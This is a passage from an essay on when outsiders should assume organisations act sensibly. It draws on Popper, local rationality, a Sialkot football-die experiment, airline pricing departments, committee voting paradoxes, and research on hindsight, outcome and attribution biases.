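Both of Davidson's arguments concern a single mind, whose beliefs must be coherent enough for others to understand. In a hospital, the purchasing department may regard fax as obsolete while the outpatient department regards it as indispensable. Charity gives us reason to expect fairly coherent beliefs from each department head, but not from the hospital as a whole. Even when each member reasons well, the combined result can be senseless, as in Dow and Perotti's model of the rejected technology. The procedure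 therefore considers one actor at a time.

Richard Grandy's *Reference, meaning, and belief* (1973) proposed replacing the principle of charity with a principle of humanity. Under this principle, an interpreter assumes that other people's beliefs and desires are related to each other and to the world in much the same way as her own. She then expects people to reach the conclusions she would have reached in their place, including the mistaken ones.

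The difference shows when the hospital's clerk looks at a confirmation slip and says that a referral has arrived. An interpreter who only wanted to make the clerk's statements true could decide that by "arrived" he means "reached the other machine". An interpreter following the principle of humanity would more likely conclude that he has a false belief, one that anyone could pick up from trusted colleagues. This interpretation also explains why he never phones to check that somebody collected the page.

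Grandy's principle is therefore a better guide than truth-maximising charity to what people in organisations will do. But it relies on the interpreter being similar to the people she interprets. A visitor trained in accounting who imagines herself in a manager's place may wrongly assume that the manager shares her priorities. The principle also can't be applied directly to a whole organisation, such as a hospital, because an interpreter can't imagine what she would do if she were one.

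### Popper's false principle

In *The Rationality Principle* (1967), the philosopher Karl Popper recommended explaining social events with a model of a typical situation, which includes people's aims and what they know about the means available. To get from the situation to an action, the theorist adds one assumption, that people act appropriately to their situation. Popper compared the role of this assumption to that of Newton's laws, which set a model of the solar system in motion.

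Popper declared the assumption false. A flustered driver desperately trying to park where there is no space is enough to refute it. But Popper still thought it was close to the truth, and advised theorists whose explanation fails a test to blame their model of the situation before blaming the assumption.

Lagueux (1993), in *Popper and the Rationality Principle*, finds four arguments for assuming at first that the actor reasons sensibly. We already know that people sometimes act inappropriately, so we learn little from finding it again, and more from correcting our model of their situation. The assumption is nearly true, so it is unlikely to be the main cause when an explanation fails badly. Giving it up would let theorists explain each event by inventing a different whim. Finally, most rival theories share the assumption, so a test that favours one theory over another can't show that the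 assumption is at fault.

The first and most practical argument is that assuming the managers reason sensibly gives the visitor something to investigate, whereas concluding that they are irrational does not. Suppose the visitor expects the managers to switch to email because they want low costs and know that email is cheaper. When they don't switch, the visitor can question this model by asking whether they know the price, whether the law allows email and whose budget would pay for the change, and can check each answer in an afternoon.

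These arguments support a research policy, but they don't show that any particular person acted sensibly. Lagueux notes that the argument from near-truth is only statistical. The model of the flustered driver could describe his situation correctly and be wrong only in the assumption that he acted appropriately.

Popper contrasts the driver with a pedestrian who jumps back from a car and collides with a cyclist. He considers the pedestrian rational because jumping was appropriate to the danger he saw. Lagueux thinks the two cases are much harder to separate than Popper supposed, since the driver may simply need to vent his frustration. But if the theorist can add that need to the driver's aims, it is hard to think of any behaviour that would count against the assumption that people reason sensibly.

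Popper's argument applies to organisations better than the other philosophical arguments do, because rules, budgets and other people's habits are all part of the situation in which each member acts. It can also explain incompetence. Winston Churchill wrote that wars are not won but only lost, which seems to imply that explaining them requires a principle of inadequate action. Popper replied that the historian should reconstruct both the situation as the general saw it and a wider view of it. An order can then be adequate to the situation the general saw, even if the wider view shows it was disastrous. Similarly, the visitor can find the outpatient manager's reasoning sound without approving of the fax.

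### The same advice in practice

Accident investigators have turned this idea into a working rule, the local rationality principle: people do what makes sense to them given their goals, knowledge and focus of attention at the time. Geraghty's *Local Rationality* traces it to Popper and Simon. Canada's National Energy Board, in an explainer also titled *Local Rationality*, lists influences on how workers understand their situation, including experience, social norms and available resources. Examining these influences is a good way to fill in an actor's axioms and options.

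Investigators began by assuming that the actor had reasoned sensibly because "human error" had so often ended an inquiry too early. Woods and Cook's *Perspectives on Human Error* opens with the astronomer Nevil Maskelyne, who fired his assistant Kinnebrook in 1796 because their observations didn't match. Another astronomer, Friedrich Bessel, later found systematic causes of imprecise observations, which showed that Maskelyne had blamed his assistant for a problem with the method.

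An investigator must also list only options that people had time to find. In 2009 a US Airways jet lost power after hitting birds near New York, and its captain landed on the Hudson River. Geraghty reports that pilots in simulations could return to LaGuardia airport, but when the investigators added a realistic 35 seconds for making the decision, the simulated plane crashed.

Geraghty also connects local rationality with power. Where bosses are much more powerful than their staff, keeping quiet or working around a rule can make sense to the person who does it, though others may later call it a failure to speak up. These sensible choices can deprive an organisation of information it needs.

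The rule has two weak points. Neward, in reading notes on a guide by the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, records the rule with the addition that "otherwise they wouldn't be doing it". Taken literally, the addition makes the rule true of anything anyone does and loses Popper's admission that there are exceptions. Geraghty goes further than Simon by dropping the idea of a hidden correct decision. That helps an investigator avoid hindsight, but it is too strong for judging organisations, because a practice such as faxing can make sense to everyone involved and still be a mistake.

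Chesterton's fence is a version of this assumption for people who want to change things. In 1929 the English writer G. K. Chesterton imagined a fence across a road. One reformer sees no use for it and wants to clear it away. A wiser one won't let him until he has found out what it was for, and then may allow him to destroy it. Leaving a useless fence up for another month does little harm, but removing one that was holding back a bull may do a lot. Chesterton's rule therefore makes sense even if most odd fences are useless, and following it gives no evidence about how many are. The rule also leaves open how long a reformer should keep looking for a reason.

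The programmer Mark Dominus reached similar advice from his own misjudgements. *Why use a digital stadiometer?* (The Universe of Discourse, his blog, 2011) describes a doctors' office that had bought an expensive electronic device for measuring patients' height. Readers online kept asking what was wrong with a ruler. A doctor told Dominus that the manual devices were always giving inaccurate readings and that the service calls to recalibrate them had cost a fortune, which none of the people speculating online had guessed. The purchase was sensible, but the office had no use for the device's radio link to a portable display, which it had fixed to the wall and never moved.

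His other main example is a novice's program in which every function passed data to the next by writing it to a temporary file. Dominus assumed that the programmer was either a beginner who didn't know the normal way or a fool. The programmer explained that he used the files to check the data at each stage while looking for bugs. He apparently didn't know about the debugger, a standard tool for that job. Dominus calls such solutions "sane but clumsy", and recommends assuming that people make bad technical decisions rationally, for reasons that aren't apparent.

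The second example combines the two explanations this inquiry is meant to separate. The hidden reason was the need to inspect the data, and bounded rationality explains the clumsy way of meeting it. John D. Cook wanted to name the advice after Dominus, and a reader of his blog post suggested a version that fits such cases better, which is to consider "ordinary stupidity and a good reason" before assuming complete stupidity.

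Dominus's evidence is limited because he reports the cases that struck him most and relies on the programmers' own accounts of why they did things. Thagard and Nisbett cite experiments in which people said they were influenced by factors that had made no difference and denied the effect of factors that had. A programmer whose code an expert has just criticised also has a motive to find a respectable reason for having written it that way.

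### When charity should give way

Thagard and Nisbett don't reject charity. They ask how much of it an observer should exercise, and distinguish five levels:

1. Don't assume in advance that people are irrational.
2. Don't give that interpretation any special favour.
3. Don't call people irrational without an empirically justified account of what they are doing instead of following the standard.
4. Call them irrational only on overwhelming evidence.
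5. Never call them irrational.

They accept the third level and consider the first two too weak to be helpful. Their case against the last two draws on experiments about judgement. In one, people said that a hospital with 15 births a day was no more likely than one with 45 to have an unusual proportion of boys on a given day. If boys and girls are equally likely, more than 60% of the babies will be boys on about 15% of days in the smaller hospital and 7% in the larger one. The answer people gave is wrong whatever their goals were. A manager who closed a small clinic because it lost an unusual share of its referrals in one month could be making the same error.

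Thagard and Nisbett concede that choices are harder to fault, because many beliefs and desires may lie behind an action and one of them could justify it. They still object to strong charity about choices, partly because observers who can never find that people chose badly have no grounds for teaching them to choose better.

Strong charity can also hide how an institution works. Thagard and Nisbett take an example from the anthropologist Ernest Gellner, who studied a religious status among the Berbers of central Morocco. People believed that God chose the holders of this status, but the tribesmen who used their services actually chose them, and the status depended on both the belief and the practice. An interpreter who explained away the contradiction would misdescribe the institution.

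Another complaint is that an ingenious observer can invent a reason for anything. The deputy who kept faxing because of last year's purchase clearly seemed to be reasoning badly. But perhaps he approved the purchase and is afraid of looking foolish, so faxing serves his interests. If it turns out he didn't approve it, perhaps he likes the machine. Thagard and Nisbett mention critics of betting experiments who defended people's poor bets by saying the bettors were maximising amusement or self-esteem. They write that such explanations may be right, but that nobody should have to entertain them without independent corroboration.

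It is fair to complain that a secret motive can be made to fit any odd choice, but explanations from stupidity, such as "they never thought of it" or "they can't do sums", fit just as easily. In either case the observer needs some fact besides the choice itself, such as a signature showing that the deputy approved the purchase. Mathematicians have made precise why behaviour alone is not enough.

Assuming that people reason well can also lead an observer to judge their character more harshly, because hidden reasons are often less flattering than mistakes. Thagard and Nisbett use an observation by the psychologist Robyn Dawes to argue that people who believe others reason perfectly will attribute harmful actions to selfishness. For example, a visitor who assumes the head of IT can't have misunderstood the figures may accuse her of protecting her budget.

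Programmers have also objected to this assumption. In *People assume everything is well motivated*, a developer of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, complains that outsiders take odd features of the code for the result of careful research. He writes that the first version that works often stays until somebody reports a problem, and that many "temporary" fixes never get replaced, which is satisficing. The outsiders' assumption also did some harm, because they wrote angry blog posts about the features instead of asking the developers. Dominus reached the opposite conclusion about the programmers in his case, but only after writing to them.

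The software engineer Avery Pennarun objects more bluntly on his blog, apenwarr (2015). He writes that it doesn't work to assume all your co-workers are making smart decisions for reasons you don't understand, because sometimes what looks like a bad idea is a bad idea. He gives no example, and Dominus, who found plenty of the code he received inept, could agree with him. But Pennarun is writing about colleagues. Someone who has worked on the same system for years, like Quine's linguist after ten years of study, is less likely to have misunderstood what she sees, so an apparent blunder is more likely to be real.

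The initial presumption should therefore be strong for an outsider and weaker for someone who knows the organisation well. It helps an observer decide what to investigate first, but the judgement of the actor's reasoning should rest on the evidence. At Thagard and Nisbett's third level, an observer who wants to call a choice badly reasoned has to show what the actor was doing instead. The mechanisms that Simon, Cyert and March described are possible explanations. A visitor with one morning's notes can't show that the hospital never considered alternatives to fax, but an auditor may be able to after interviewing the managers, reading ten years of minutes and finding that nobody ever raised the question.

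## What local reasons can outsiders fail to see?

The auditor might instead find in the hospital's minutes that somebody proposed email years ago and the managers turned it down. Their reason could involve someone's pay, a contract, a promise, a fact that only insiders know, or the way the hospital divides its decisions. Outsiders rarely get to check such reasons, but economists have done so in some detail for football factories in Pakistan and for an American airline.

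### A better tool that workers didn't want

Factories in the Pakistani city of Sialkot make about 30 million footballs a year. A standard ball has 20 hexagons and 12 pentagons, which workers called cutters stamp out of sheets of artificial leather with a metal die. Hexagons fit together without gaps, so cutters waste only about 8% of a sheet on them. Pentagons leave gaps, and cutters using the usual die wasted 20% to 24%.

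Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017), in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, describe how they developed a better die. They offered a consultant $4,125 to develop a cost-saving innovation, but he couldn't improve on the existing technology. Then one of the researchers saw a YouTube video of a Chinese factory that cut pentagons in a different pattern, and he and an architect designed a die to match. The new die let a cutter get 272 pentagons from a sheet instead of about 250. The researchers later learned that mathematicians already knew the pattern and that Wikipedia had a picture of it.

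For the median firm, the die reduced the cost of the leather in each pentagon by 6.76%. Pentagons use about a third of the leather, and leather makes up about 45% of total costs, so the saving was about 1% of total costs (0.0676 × 0.33 × 0.45). Profit margins averaged only 8%. Even if pentagons took twice as long to cut, paying for all the extra time would add just 0.15% to the firm's total costs. The median firm could save $413 a month and recover the cost of switching, including the die, in 43 days.

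In May 2012 the researchers gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms and showed their cutters how to use it. Fifteen months later, only five had made more than 1,000 balls with it. Anyone who had seen the costs and savings could reasonably have concluded that the other owners were bad at business.

But more than 90% of the firms paid their cutters a fixed sum per ball, and the new die was slower because cutters had to place it more carefully. In later tests, cutting a sheet took an average of 2 minutes 52 seconds with the new die, compared with about 2 minutes 15 seconds with the old one. The new die produced more pentagons per sheet, so each pentagon took about 17% longer. A cutter who spent a third of his time on pentagons would earn about 5% less per hour, but he couldn't have known in advance that the loss would be so small. If he feared that pentagons would take twice as long, he would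 have expected to lose a quarter of his hourly pay, while the owner kept everything saved on leather.

When the researchers asked 18 firms why they weren't using the die, ten gave their cutters' unwillingness as the main reason. Some cutters also misled their employers. One owner told the field staff that the die produced only two to four extra pentagons a sheet. His cutter told them privately that he could get 10 to 12 more, but said two to four when the owner walked in and asked. The owner had him cut a sheet on the spot. It yielded 275 pentagons in 2 minutes 25 seconds, and the firm later adopted the die. A few minutes of watching was enough to correct the owner's mistake, but the cutter already knew what the die could do and had a stake in hiding it.

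Atkin and colleagues use a model to explain why owners believed cutters who had a reason to mislead them. In the model, cutters know more than owners about new tools. Both want a tool that is faster, and neither wants one that is slower and saves nothing. They disagree only about a tool that is slower but saves material, which only the owner wants. Suppose that out of ten new tools, six are slower and save nothing, three are faster, and one, like the new die, is slower but saves material. An owner who ignores his cutter and adopts nothing makes the right choice six times. If he follows the cutter's advice, he makes the right choice nine times and misses only the tool that saves material.

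### What happened when cutters had something to gain

In September 2013 the researchers randomly divided the 31 firms that had received the die and were still making footballs into two groups. They reminded owners in both groups about the die and offered another demonstration. In one group, they also explained the conflict of interest to the owner and offered one cutter and one printer a bonus of about a month's pay ($150 for the cutter and $120 for the printer). To earn it, the workers had to show the owner that they could use the die well.

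Each group included 13 firms that hadn't yet adopted the die. Within six months, five firms in the bonus group had adopted it and none in the other group had. If the same five firms would have adopted it anyway, random assignment would have put all five in the bonus group only about 2% of the time. But the sample is small, and the effect looked weaker a year later, when one firm without the bonus had also adopted the die.

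The bonuses probably did more than pay for the switch. The whole payment, including $50 for the owner's expenses, was worth $320, less than the median firm would save in a month. Atkin and colleagues calculated that known one-off costs could explain the earlier refusals of nine firms in ten only if those firms faced interest rates of about 14% a month or more, but owners reported rates of 9% to 25% a year. The reminder can't explain the difference either, because both groups received it.

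The experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from the money. Owners in the bonus group also heard why their cutters might oppose the die, and this could have made the owners more sceptical of what the cutters told them. Under either explanation, the conflict of interest was part of the problem.

Two other observations support this explanation. One large firm that had received nothing from the researchers bought 40 of the new dies. Unusually for Sialkot, it paid cutters a monthly salary with a performance bonus. The second observation concerns a die that became available in 1994 and made cutters faster by cutting two pentagons at once. All 14 owners who remembered when they adopted it said they did so within six months, and 23 of 24 recalled no resistance from cutters.

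Owners could have solved the problem by sharing some of the savings with their cutters, but hardly any did. When the researchers asked why, the most common answer was that workers would expect more payments in future. Some owners said workers would find the payments unfair, and others said they had never thought of the idea. The fear of future demands is a hidden local reason, whereas owners who never thought of sharing the savings show bounded rationality. The researchers couldn't tell which mattered more.

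In Sialkot, the people who did the work stood to lose from the improvement. An improvement may also fail because nobody stands to gain much from it. In an online discussion of poor cup holders in American cars, one participant asked which specific person would lose their job over complaints, and argued that if nobody would, nobody had an incentive to fix the cup holders. Another offered to bet at 4 to 1 that an executive who made a brand famous for its cup holders would have a better chance of reaching the top. Neither had evidence from a car company, but asking whose job depends on a fix is a good way to find stakes like the one the hospital's head of IT had.

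### Contracts and promises

An organisation may also have agreed not to do what an outsider recommends. Some customers of the Sialkot factories have asked them to use the same dies as on earlier orders. A visitor who sees an old die on the press might blame the owner or the cutter, even though the customer asked for it.

Airlines face a similar constraint because they sell tickets through shared reservation networks. These networks show the same fares to travel agents and to customers at home, and they limit how many different fares a flight can have. *Researchers peer into the black box of airline pricing* (Walsh, 2023) reports that the gap between one fare and the next is sometimes more than $100. When the airline studied would have liked to raise a price by $100, it did so only about 20% of the time, because it had no fare at the right level. A passenger who sees a price stay the same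 for weeks and then jump may suspect a trick or carelessness.

Promises, even unwritten ones, can have the same effect. Suppose a cutter is paid 1.5 rupees a ball and cuts panels for 100 balls an hour, so he earns 150 rupees an hour. He then finds a quicker method, cuts panels for 150 balls an hour and earns 225 rupees. The owner could cut the rate to 1 rupee and pay him 150 rupees an hour again, but other cutters would see this and keep their own discoveries to themselves. An owner who promises never to change the rate may therefore do better over the years, even though an outsider would say he is paying too much.

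Atkin and colleagues suggest that piece rates in Sialkot may have rarely changed because a fixed rate encourages cutters to reveal new methods, if most of those methods save labour. The new die didn't save labour and would have called for a higher rate, but owners may have been reluctant to reopen the subject of rates. The wage records fit this account but don't prove it. Of 24 firms with complete records, ten kept their head cutter's rate the same for 13 months while prices were rising by 8.4% a year. Custom could also explain that, since most rates were round numbers such as 1 or 1.5 rupees.

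### Inside knowledge and better uses of time

Insiders sometimes keep their reasons secret. Two of Sialkot's largest firms wouldn't let the researchers see how they made their footballs. Both were known to supply Adidas, and the researchers suspected the firms already knew the better way to cut pentagons. If a firm like that turned down the free die, an outsider might call it backward when it was really protecting a trade secret.

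Insiders can also exaggerate the importance of what they know. Four of the 18 firms that explained why they weren't using the die gave printing problems as their main reason. The die left pairs of pentagons joined differently, so printers needed new screens. Someone who looked just at the cutting room would have missed this cost, but a designer charged only about $6 for a new screen design. The researchers thought it more likely that the printers were resisting too, since most were also on piece rates and some feared the die would slow them down.

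Staff may also have something better to do. *Never attribute to stupidity that which is adequately explained by opportunity cost*, a 2020 blog post, argues that this is the usual reason why an obvious improvement hasn't happened at a start-up. The opportunity cost of a choice is the value of the best alternative given up for it. Suppose the hospital's IT team has 60 free working days this year. Moving referrals to email would take all 60 days and save €75,000 a year. Repairing the appointment system would take just as long but save €200,000 a year, so the team should do that instead. The visitor is right that email would pay for itself, but doesn't know about the other projects.

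The post's author thinks that opportunity cost explains less at large companies, where a change is more likely to cause trouble elsewhere, for instance by upsetting advertisers. The explanation is also easy to abuse, because anyone can say they were busy with something more important. It is convincing only if they can name the other work and show that it was worth more. And if nobody at the hospital ever put email on the list of projects, the managers never considered it, so they can't have rejected it in favour of something better.

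### How three departments set an airline fare

Suppose an airline can sell 50 seats on a flight at $100 each, or 45 at $120. The higher fare brings in $5,400 instead of $5,000 and leaves five more seats to sell. A company that set all its prices together to maximise profit would never choose $100. Yet Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues (2021), in *Organizational Structure and Pricing*, found that a large American airline routinely offered fares like this. According to the airline's own estimates of demand, the lowest fare available was too low in this sense in 98% of cases.

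The researchers had two years of data on 470 domestic routes, along with the airline's internal forecasts and the code of its pricing program. Three departments supply the inputs:

- Network planning decides which routes to fly, how often and with how many seats.
- The pricing department draws up a menu of fares, with conditions such as buying at least 14 days ahead.
- Revenue management forecasts how many people will buy at each fare, and adjusts its forecasts as bookings come in.

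The program then decides how many seats to offer at each fare on the menu. It does this with a heuristic, a shortcut that gives a usable answer without solving the whole problem. In the simplest case there is a low fare *p*<sub>L</sub> for people who book early and a high fare *p*<sub>H</sub> for people who book late. If *D* is the number of late customers, it is worth holding back a *y*th seat for them as long as

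P(*D* ≥ *y*) > *p*<sub>L</sub>/*p*<sub>H</sub>.

With fares of $150 and $300, the airline should hold back a seat if it has more than an even chance of selling it later for $300. If revenue management forecasts 20 late customers, the program therefore holds back about 20 seats. If the forecast is 23, it holds back about 23, and the cheap seats run out sooner.

Real menus have more fares, so the program combines all the fares above a given one into a single average. It also treats all future sales as happening in one period. It prices each flight separately, ignoring rivals' fares and the airline's own next departure. When a plane has plenty of empty seats, the program offers the lowest fare on the menu, even if a higher one would bring in more money.

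Revenue management knows this makes tickets too cheap, but it has no control over the menu or the program's design. It does control the forecasts, so it inflates them. The forecasts exceeded actual demand by 15% on average, and by nearly 25% early in the booking period. By the department's own estimates, this reduced the share of flights priced too low from 98% to 38%. An outsider who saw only the forecasts would think the forecasters were incompetent, because they made the same error month after month.

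When Hortaçsu and colleagues simulated the obvious solution, removing the fares that are too low, revenue fell by about 5%. It fell because the correction relied on the department's demand estimates, which were inaccurate. Part of the problem was that they ignored passengers who would switch to another flight. Making the forecasts more accurate also reduced revenue. Inflating them further could help, but even an increase of more than half would have raised revenue by less than 1%, and the airline also judges the department on the accuracy of its forecasts. Neither department could gain much by changing its own input while the other's stayed the same.

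The cutters in Sialkot were protecting their pay, but the researchers found no sign that the airline's departments had conflicting incentives. Each department had a hidden local reason for its odd behaviour, which was what the other department and the program would do with its input. But the arrangement exists because of bounded rationality. Even for the smallest flights, choosing fares and numbers of seats together would mean comparing more than 10<sup>1000</sup> possibilities, so the airline divides up the problem and uses a shortcut.

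The researchers took some time to reach this view, even though they had the airline's code. "We initially didn't know how to rationalize the things we were seeing," one of them, Olivia Natan, told Walsh. An earlier abstract of *Organizational Structure and Pricing* describes the same practices as miscoordination and concludes that the teams did not optimally allow for one another's biases. In the final version, Hortacsu and colleagues (2024) conclude that the prices make sense given how the airline divides its decisions. The evidence for this is good but incomplete, because they could simulate only a few of the changes each department might have made.

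The airline might still do better with a different structure. In a simulation of routes with at most two flights a day, it earned 14% more revenue when it set all its prices together using accurate estimates of demand. Decker (2026) argues that airlines lose money by planning in separate units and would profit from better internal organisation. Natan told Walsh that the researchers' solution could not be put into practice. The working paper treats the 14% difference as a minimum estimate of what reorganisation, extra computing and other obstacles would cost. But that assumes the airline would already have changed if it were worthwhile, which Decker doubts.

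### When a committee has no single reason

The airline's departments had separate tasks, but a group can also produce a puzzling result when all its members consider the same questions. Suppose three hospital managers must decide whether to replace fax with email. They agree to switch only if email is both lawful (A) and reliable (B), and they decide each question by majority vote.

| Manager | A: email is lawful | B: email is reliable | A and B: switch to email |
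|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each manager is consistent, but the minutes will record that email is lawful, that it is reliable, and that the hospital shouldn't switch to it because it isn't both. A visitor who reads the minutes as one person's reasoning will find a contradiction.

Ben voted against email because he thinks it is unreliable, and Carla because she thinks it is unlawful, but a majority of the committee rejected each view. Asking for the hospital's real reason therefore doesn't help. Anyone who wants to know why the hospital still faxes has to reconstruct Ben's and Carla's reasoning separately and then find out how the committee counted their votes.

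Changing the voting rule can remove this contradiction, but List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that no rule can guarantee consistent group answers while meeting a few modest conditions. Roughly, the rule must accept any consistent set of views from each member, give all members equal weight, and settle every question in the same way, using only the votes on that question. The committee could avoid the contradiction by voting only on A and B and switching to email, as those results imply, or by voting only on the switch and keeping the fax.

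The choice of voting procedure can decide the outcome. Pettit's essay *Groups with Minds of Their Own* gives a legal example. Three judges must order a retrial if the original trial used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced the defendant to confess. One judge finds only inadmissible evidence, another finds only a forced confession, and the third finds neither. If they vote on the retrial itself, the defendant gets one by two votes to one. If they vote on each ground separately, both grounds fail by two votes to one, so the defendant gets no retrial.

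List and Pettit show that such conflicts are possible, not that they are common. If each of three managers is equally likely to hold any of the four combinations of views on A and B, independently of the others, the contradiction arises in 6 cases out of 64, or about 9%. Real committees talk before they vote and often come to agree, which should make the contradiction rarer. It can't arise if a single director decides everything.

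Philosophers disagree about what this means for the idea that groups have minds. Flanagan (2017) concludes that group agency, unlike individual agency, is not rational. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports an empirical test and concludes that the problem is one of institutional design and leaves no special gap between a group's attitudes and its members'. On either view, a visitor can't infer from the committee's contradictory minutes that any member reasoned badly.

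## When do outside observers misjudge a choice?

Someone who reads a committee's minutes years later usually knows how the decision turned out, but the committee didn't know that when it chose. Psychologists have measured how knowing the outcome changes people's judgements, and their results help explain how an outsider can misjudge a choice even with all the relevant documents.

### Knowing how it turned out

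*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes an experiment in which students in Israel read a short account of a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a sentence giving the result, which was different for each group: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or one of two kinds of stalemate. All the students then estimated how likely each result had been, given the passage. Those who hadn't read a result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%.

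Fischhoff did the same with a near-riot in Atlanta and two cases of psychotherapy. In all 24 comparisons, students thought a result more likely if they had read that it happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after learning that it happened. When he asked other students to answer as if they hadn't known the result, the average difference was still 9.2 points.

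Learning how a decision turned out can reverse a reviewer's verdict on it. In Fischhoff's first experiment, learning a result roughly doubled the odds people gave it. Suppose the hospital's managers move referrals from fax to email to save €75,000 a year. They estimate a 10% chance each year of a serious cyberattack costing €500,000, which is an average loss of €50,000 a year, so the move looks worthwhile. Then the attack happens. A reviewer who doubles the odds will think the managers faced an 18% chance of an attack and an average loss of about €91,000, and will conclude that they should have kept the fax.

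People sometimes have good reason to revise their estimates after an event. Fischhoff gives the example of a judge who knows of four earlier wars just like the one in question, two of which the Gurkhas won. If she learns of another Gurkha victory, she can properly raise her estimate of their chances above 50%. But the generals didn't know about that victory, so she can't blame them for not taking it into account.

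Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports that Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021, with an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 participants. (A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary.) Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and an effect of only 0.12 standard deviations when they pooled all their comparisons. The atlas lists a second failure, from 2024, but its summary is so similar to Seda's that both may describe the same data. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a small overall effect of about 0.35 standard deviations. The bias is probably real, but the typical outsider may show less of it than Fischhoff's students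 did.

*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's review, concludes that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time might reduce it.

### Knowing what the actor didn't know

In a third experiment, Fischhoff asked students to guess how other students, who didn't know the result, had answered. Those who knew a result attributed some of their own hindsight to the others. For 14 of 16 results, they guessed higher probabilities than students who made the same guess without knowing the result, and the average difference was 8.7 points. Anyone who second-guesses a manager must also work out how a situation looked to someone who knew less.

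People who know something find it hard to predict the judgements of people who don't. The economists Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber named this problem the curse of knowledge in 1989. In their experiments, participants who knew some companies' actual earnings had to predict the forecasts of others who didn't. Their knowledge influenced their predictions even though they would have earned more by ignoring it. Letting them trade in a market reduced the error by about half.

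The curse makes it harder to judge whether a choice was a mistake, because that depends on whether the actor could have found the facts with a worthwhile amount of effort. Once an outsider knows a fact, it seems easy to find. Factory owners in Sialkot missed a better way of cutting pentagons that was on Wikipedia, and so did the consultant whom Atkin and colleagues asked to look for savings. Yet a critic who already knows the method could easily say that any owner with an internet connection should have known about it.

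### Judging a bet by whether it won

People can also misjudge a decision when they know the exact odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 undergraduates to rate medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that stopped him from working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it, and his physician decided to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man died, although the risk was the same in both versions.

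The students might have suspected that the physician knew more than they had been told, so Baron and Hershey also used bets on a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his thinking at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200 instead, they rated his thinking at 15.1 if the bet would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

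In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one outcome. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. They used a single medical story. They also had no group that judged the decision without an outcome, so they couldn't tell whether success raises the rating or failure lowers it.

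Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students whether outcomes should count when judging a decision, and seven said no. In the newer study, the average answer was above 4 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes", and only 44 people said no. Even those 44 rated the successful decision higher than the unsuccessful one, at 1.71 against 0.96. But most of the others apparently believed that outcomes should count and judged accordingly.

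Judging a decision by its outcome is sometimes reasonable. Baron and Hershey point out that when an observer has little else to go on, an outcome can be evidence of what the decision-maker knew, particularly if the decision-maker has a motive to mislead. Suppose half of all boards are careful and half are careless, and that 20% of careful boards' projects fail but 40% of careless boards' projects do. One failure raises the chance that a board is careless from 50% to 67%. Five independent failures in a row raise it to 97%. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a guide for transport officials, cites business writers who call outcomes "irrelevant as a measure of decision quality". This is good advice for a board that can review its own papers, but it is too strict for an outsider who doesn't have them.

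### Blaming the person instead of the situation

Outsiders also tend to make what the psychologist Lee Ross called the fundamental attribution error. In the 1977 definition that CiteOriginal's *Quoted Definition* reproduces, people "underestimate the impact of situational factors" on behaviour and overestimate the role of personal dispositions.

In a classic experiment, reported in *The Attribution of Attitudes* (Jones and Harris, 1967), 51 American students read a short exam essay for or against Fidel Castro's Cuba and estimated what its writer really thought. When the writer had chosen which side to take, students rated the writer of a favourable essay at 59.6 and the writer of a critical one at 17.4, on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for him). When the exam question had told the writer which side to take, the essay was poor evidence of his opinion, but students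 still rated the two writers at 44.1 and 22.9, half the original gap.

Jones and Harris ran further experiments partly to check whether some students had overlooked the exam question or hadn't believed it. They concluded that people do allow for circumstances, but perhaps less than they should. FORRT's *Cultural variation in correspondence bias* reports that a similar study in Many Labs 2, a large replication project, also found in 2018 that people judged an essay writer's attitude partly by the essay.

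Some researchers question the evidence for this error. In another well-known demonstration, a quiz game, contestants thought the questioners were cleverer than themselves, although the roles were arbitrary and gave them no good reason to think so. Gibbins and Walker (1996), in *Social roles, social norms, and self-presentation in the quiz effect*, reproduced this result in Australia but suggested that the contestants may just have been modest. Modesty can't explain the essay experiment, because the students there judged a stranger without comparing him with themselves.

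*On the Robustness and Generality of the Correspondence Bias* reports three studies that gave people full information about a situation and its effect on behaviour. People still showed this bias, even when a simple subtraction would have avoided it, and they also showed it when judging inanimate objects. They may fail to subtract the effect of circumstances from whatever they judge, rather than favour explanations from character in particular.

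People seem to allow for circumstances more readily when judging themselves than when judging others. *Influence of the Fundamental Attribution Error on Perceptions of Blame and Negligence* (2021) describes an experiment in which 360 people judged an imaginary car accident. The circumstances affected how much they blamed the situation only when they imagined themselves as the driver.

Observers could easily make this error about the airline forecasters who inflated demand to make up for a fare menu they couldn't change. People also make it about whole organisations, whose supposed character they call a culture. A visitor might say that the hospital uses fax because it has a bureaucratic culture. If her only evidence for the culture is the fax, she has explained nothing. Jones and Harris give a similar example of circular reasoning, the claim that someone dominated a meeting "because he is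 dominant".

### The halo effect, and excuses for the successful

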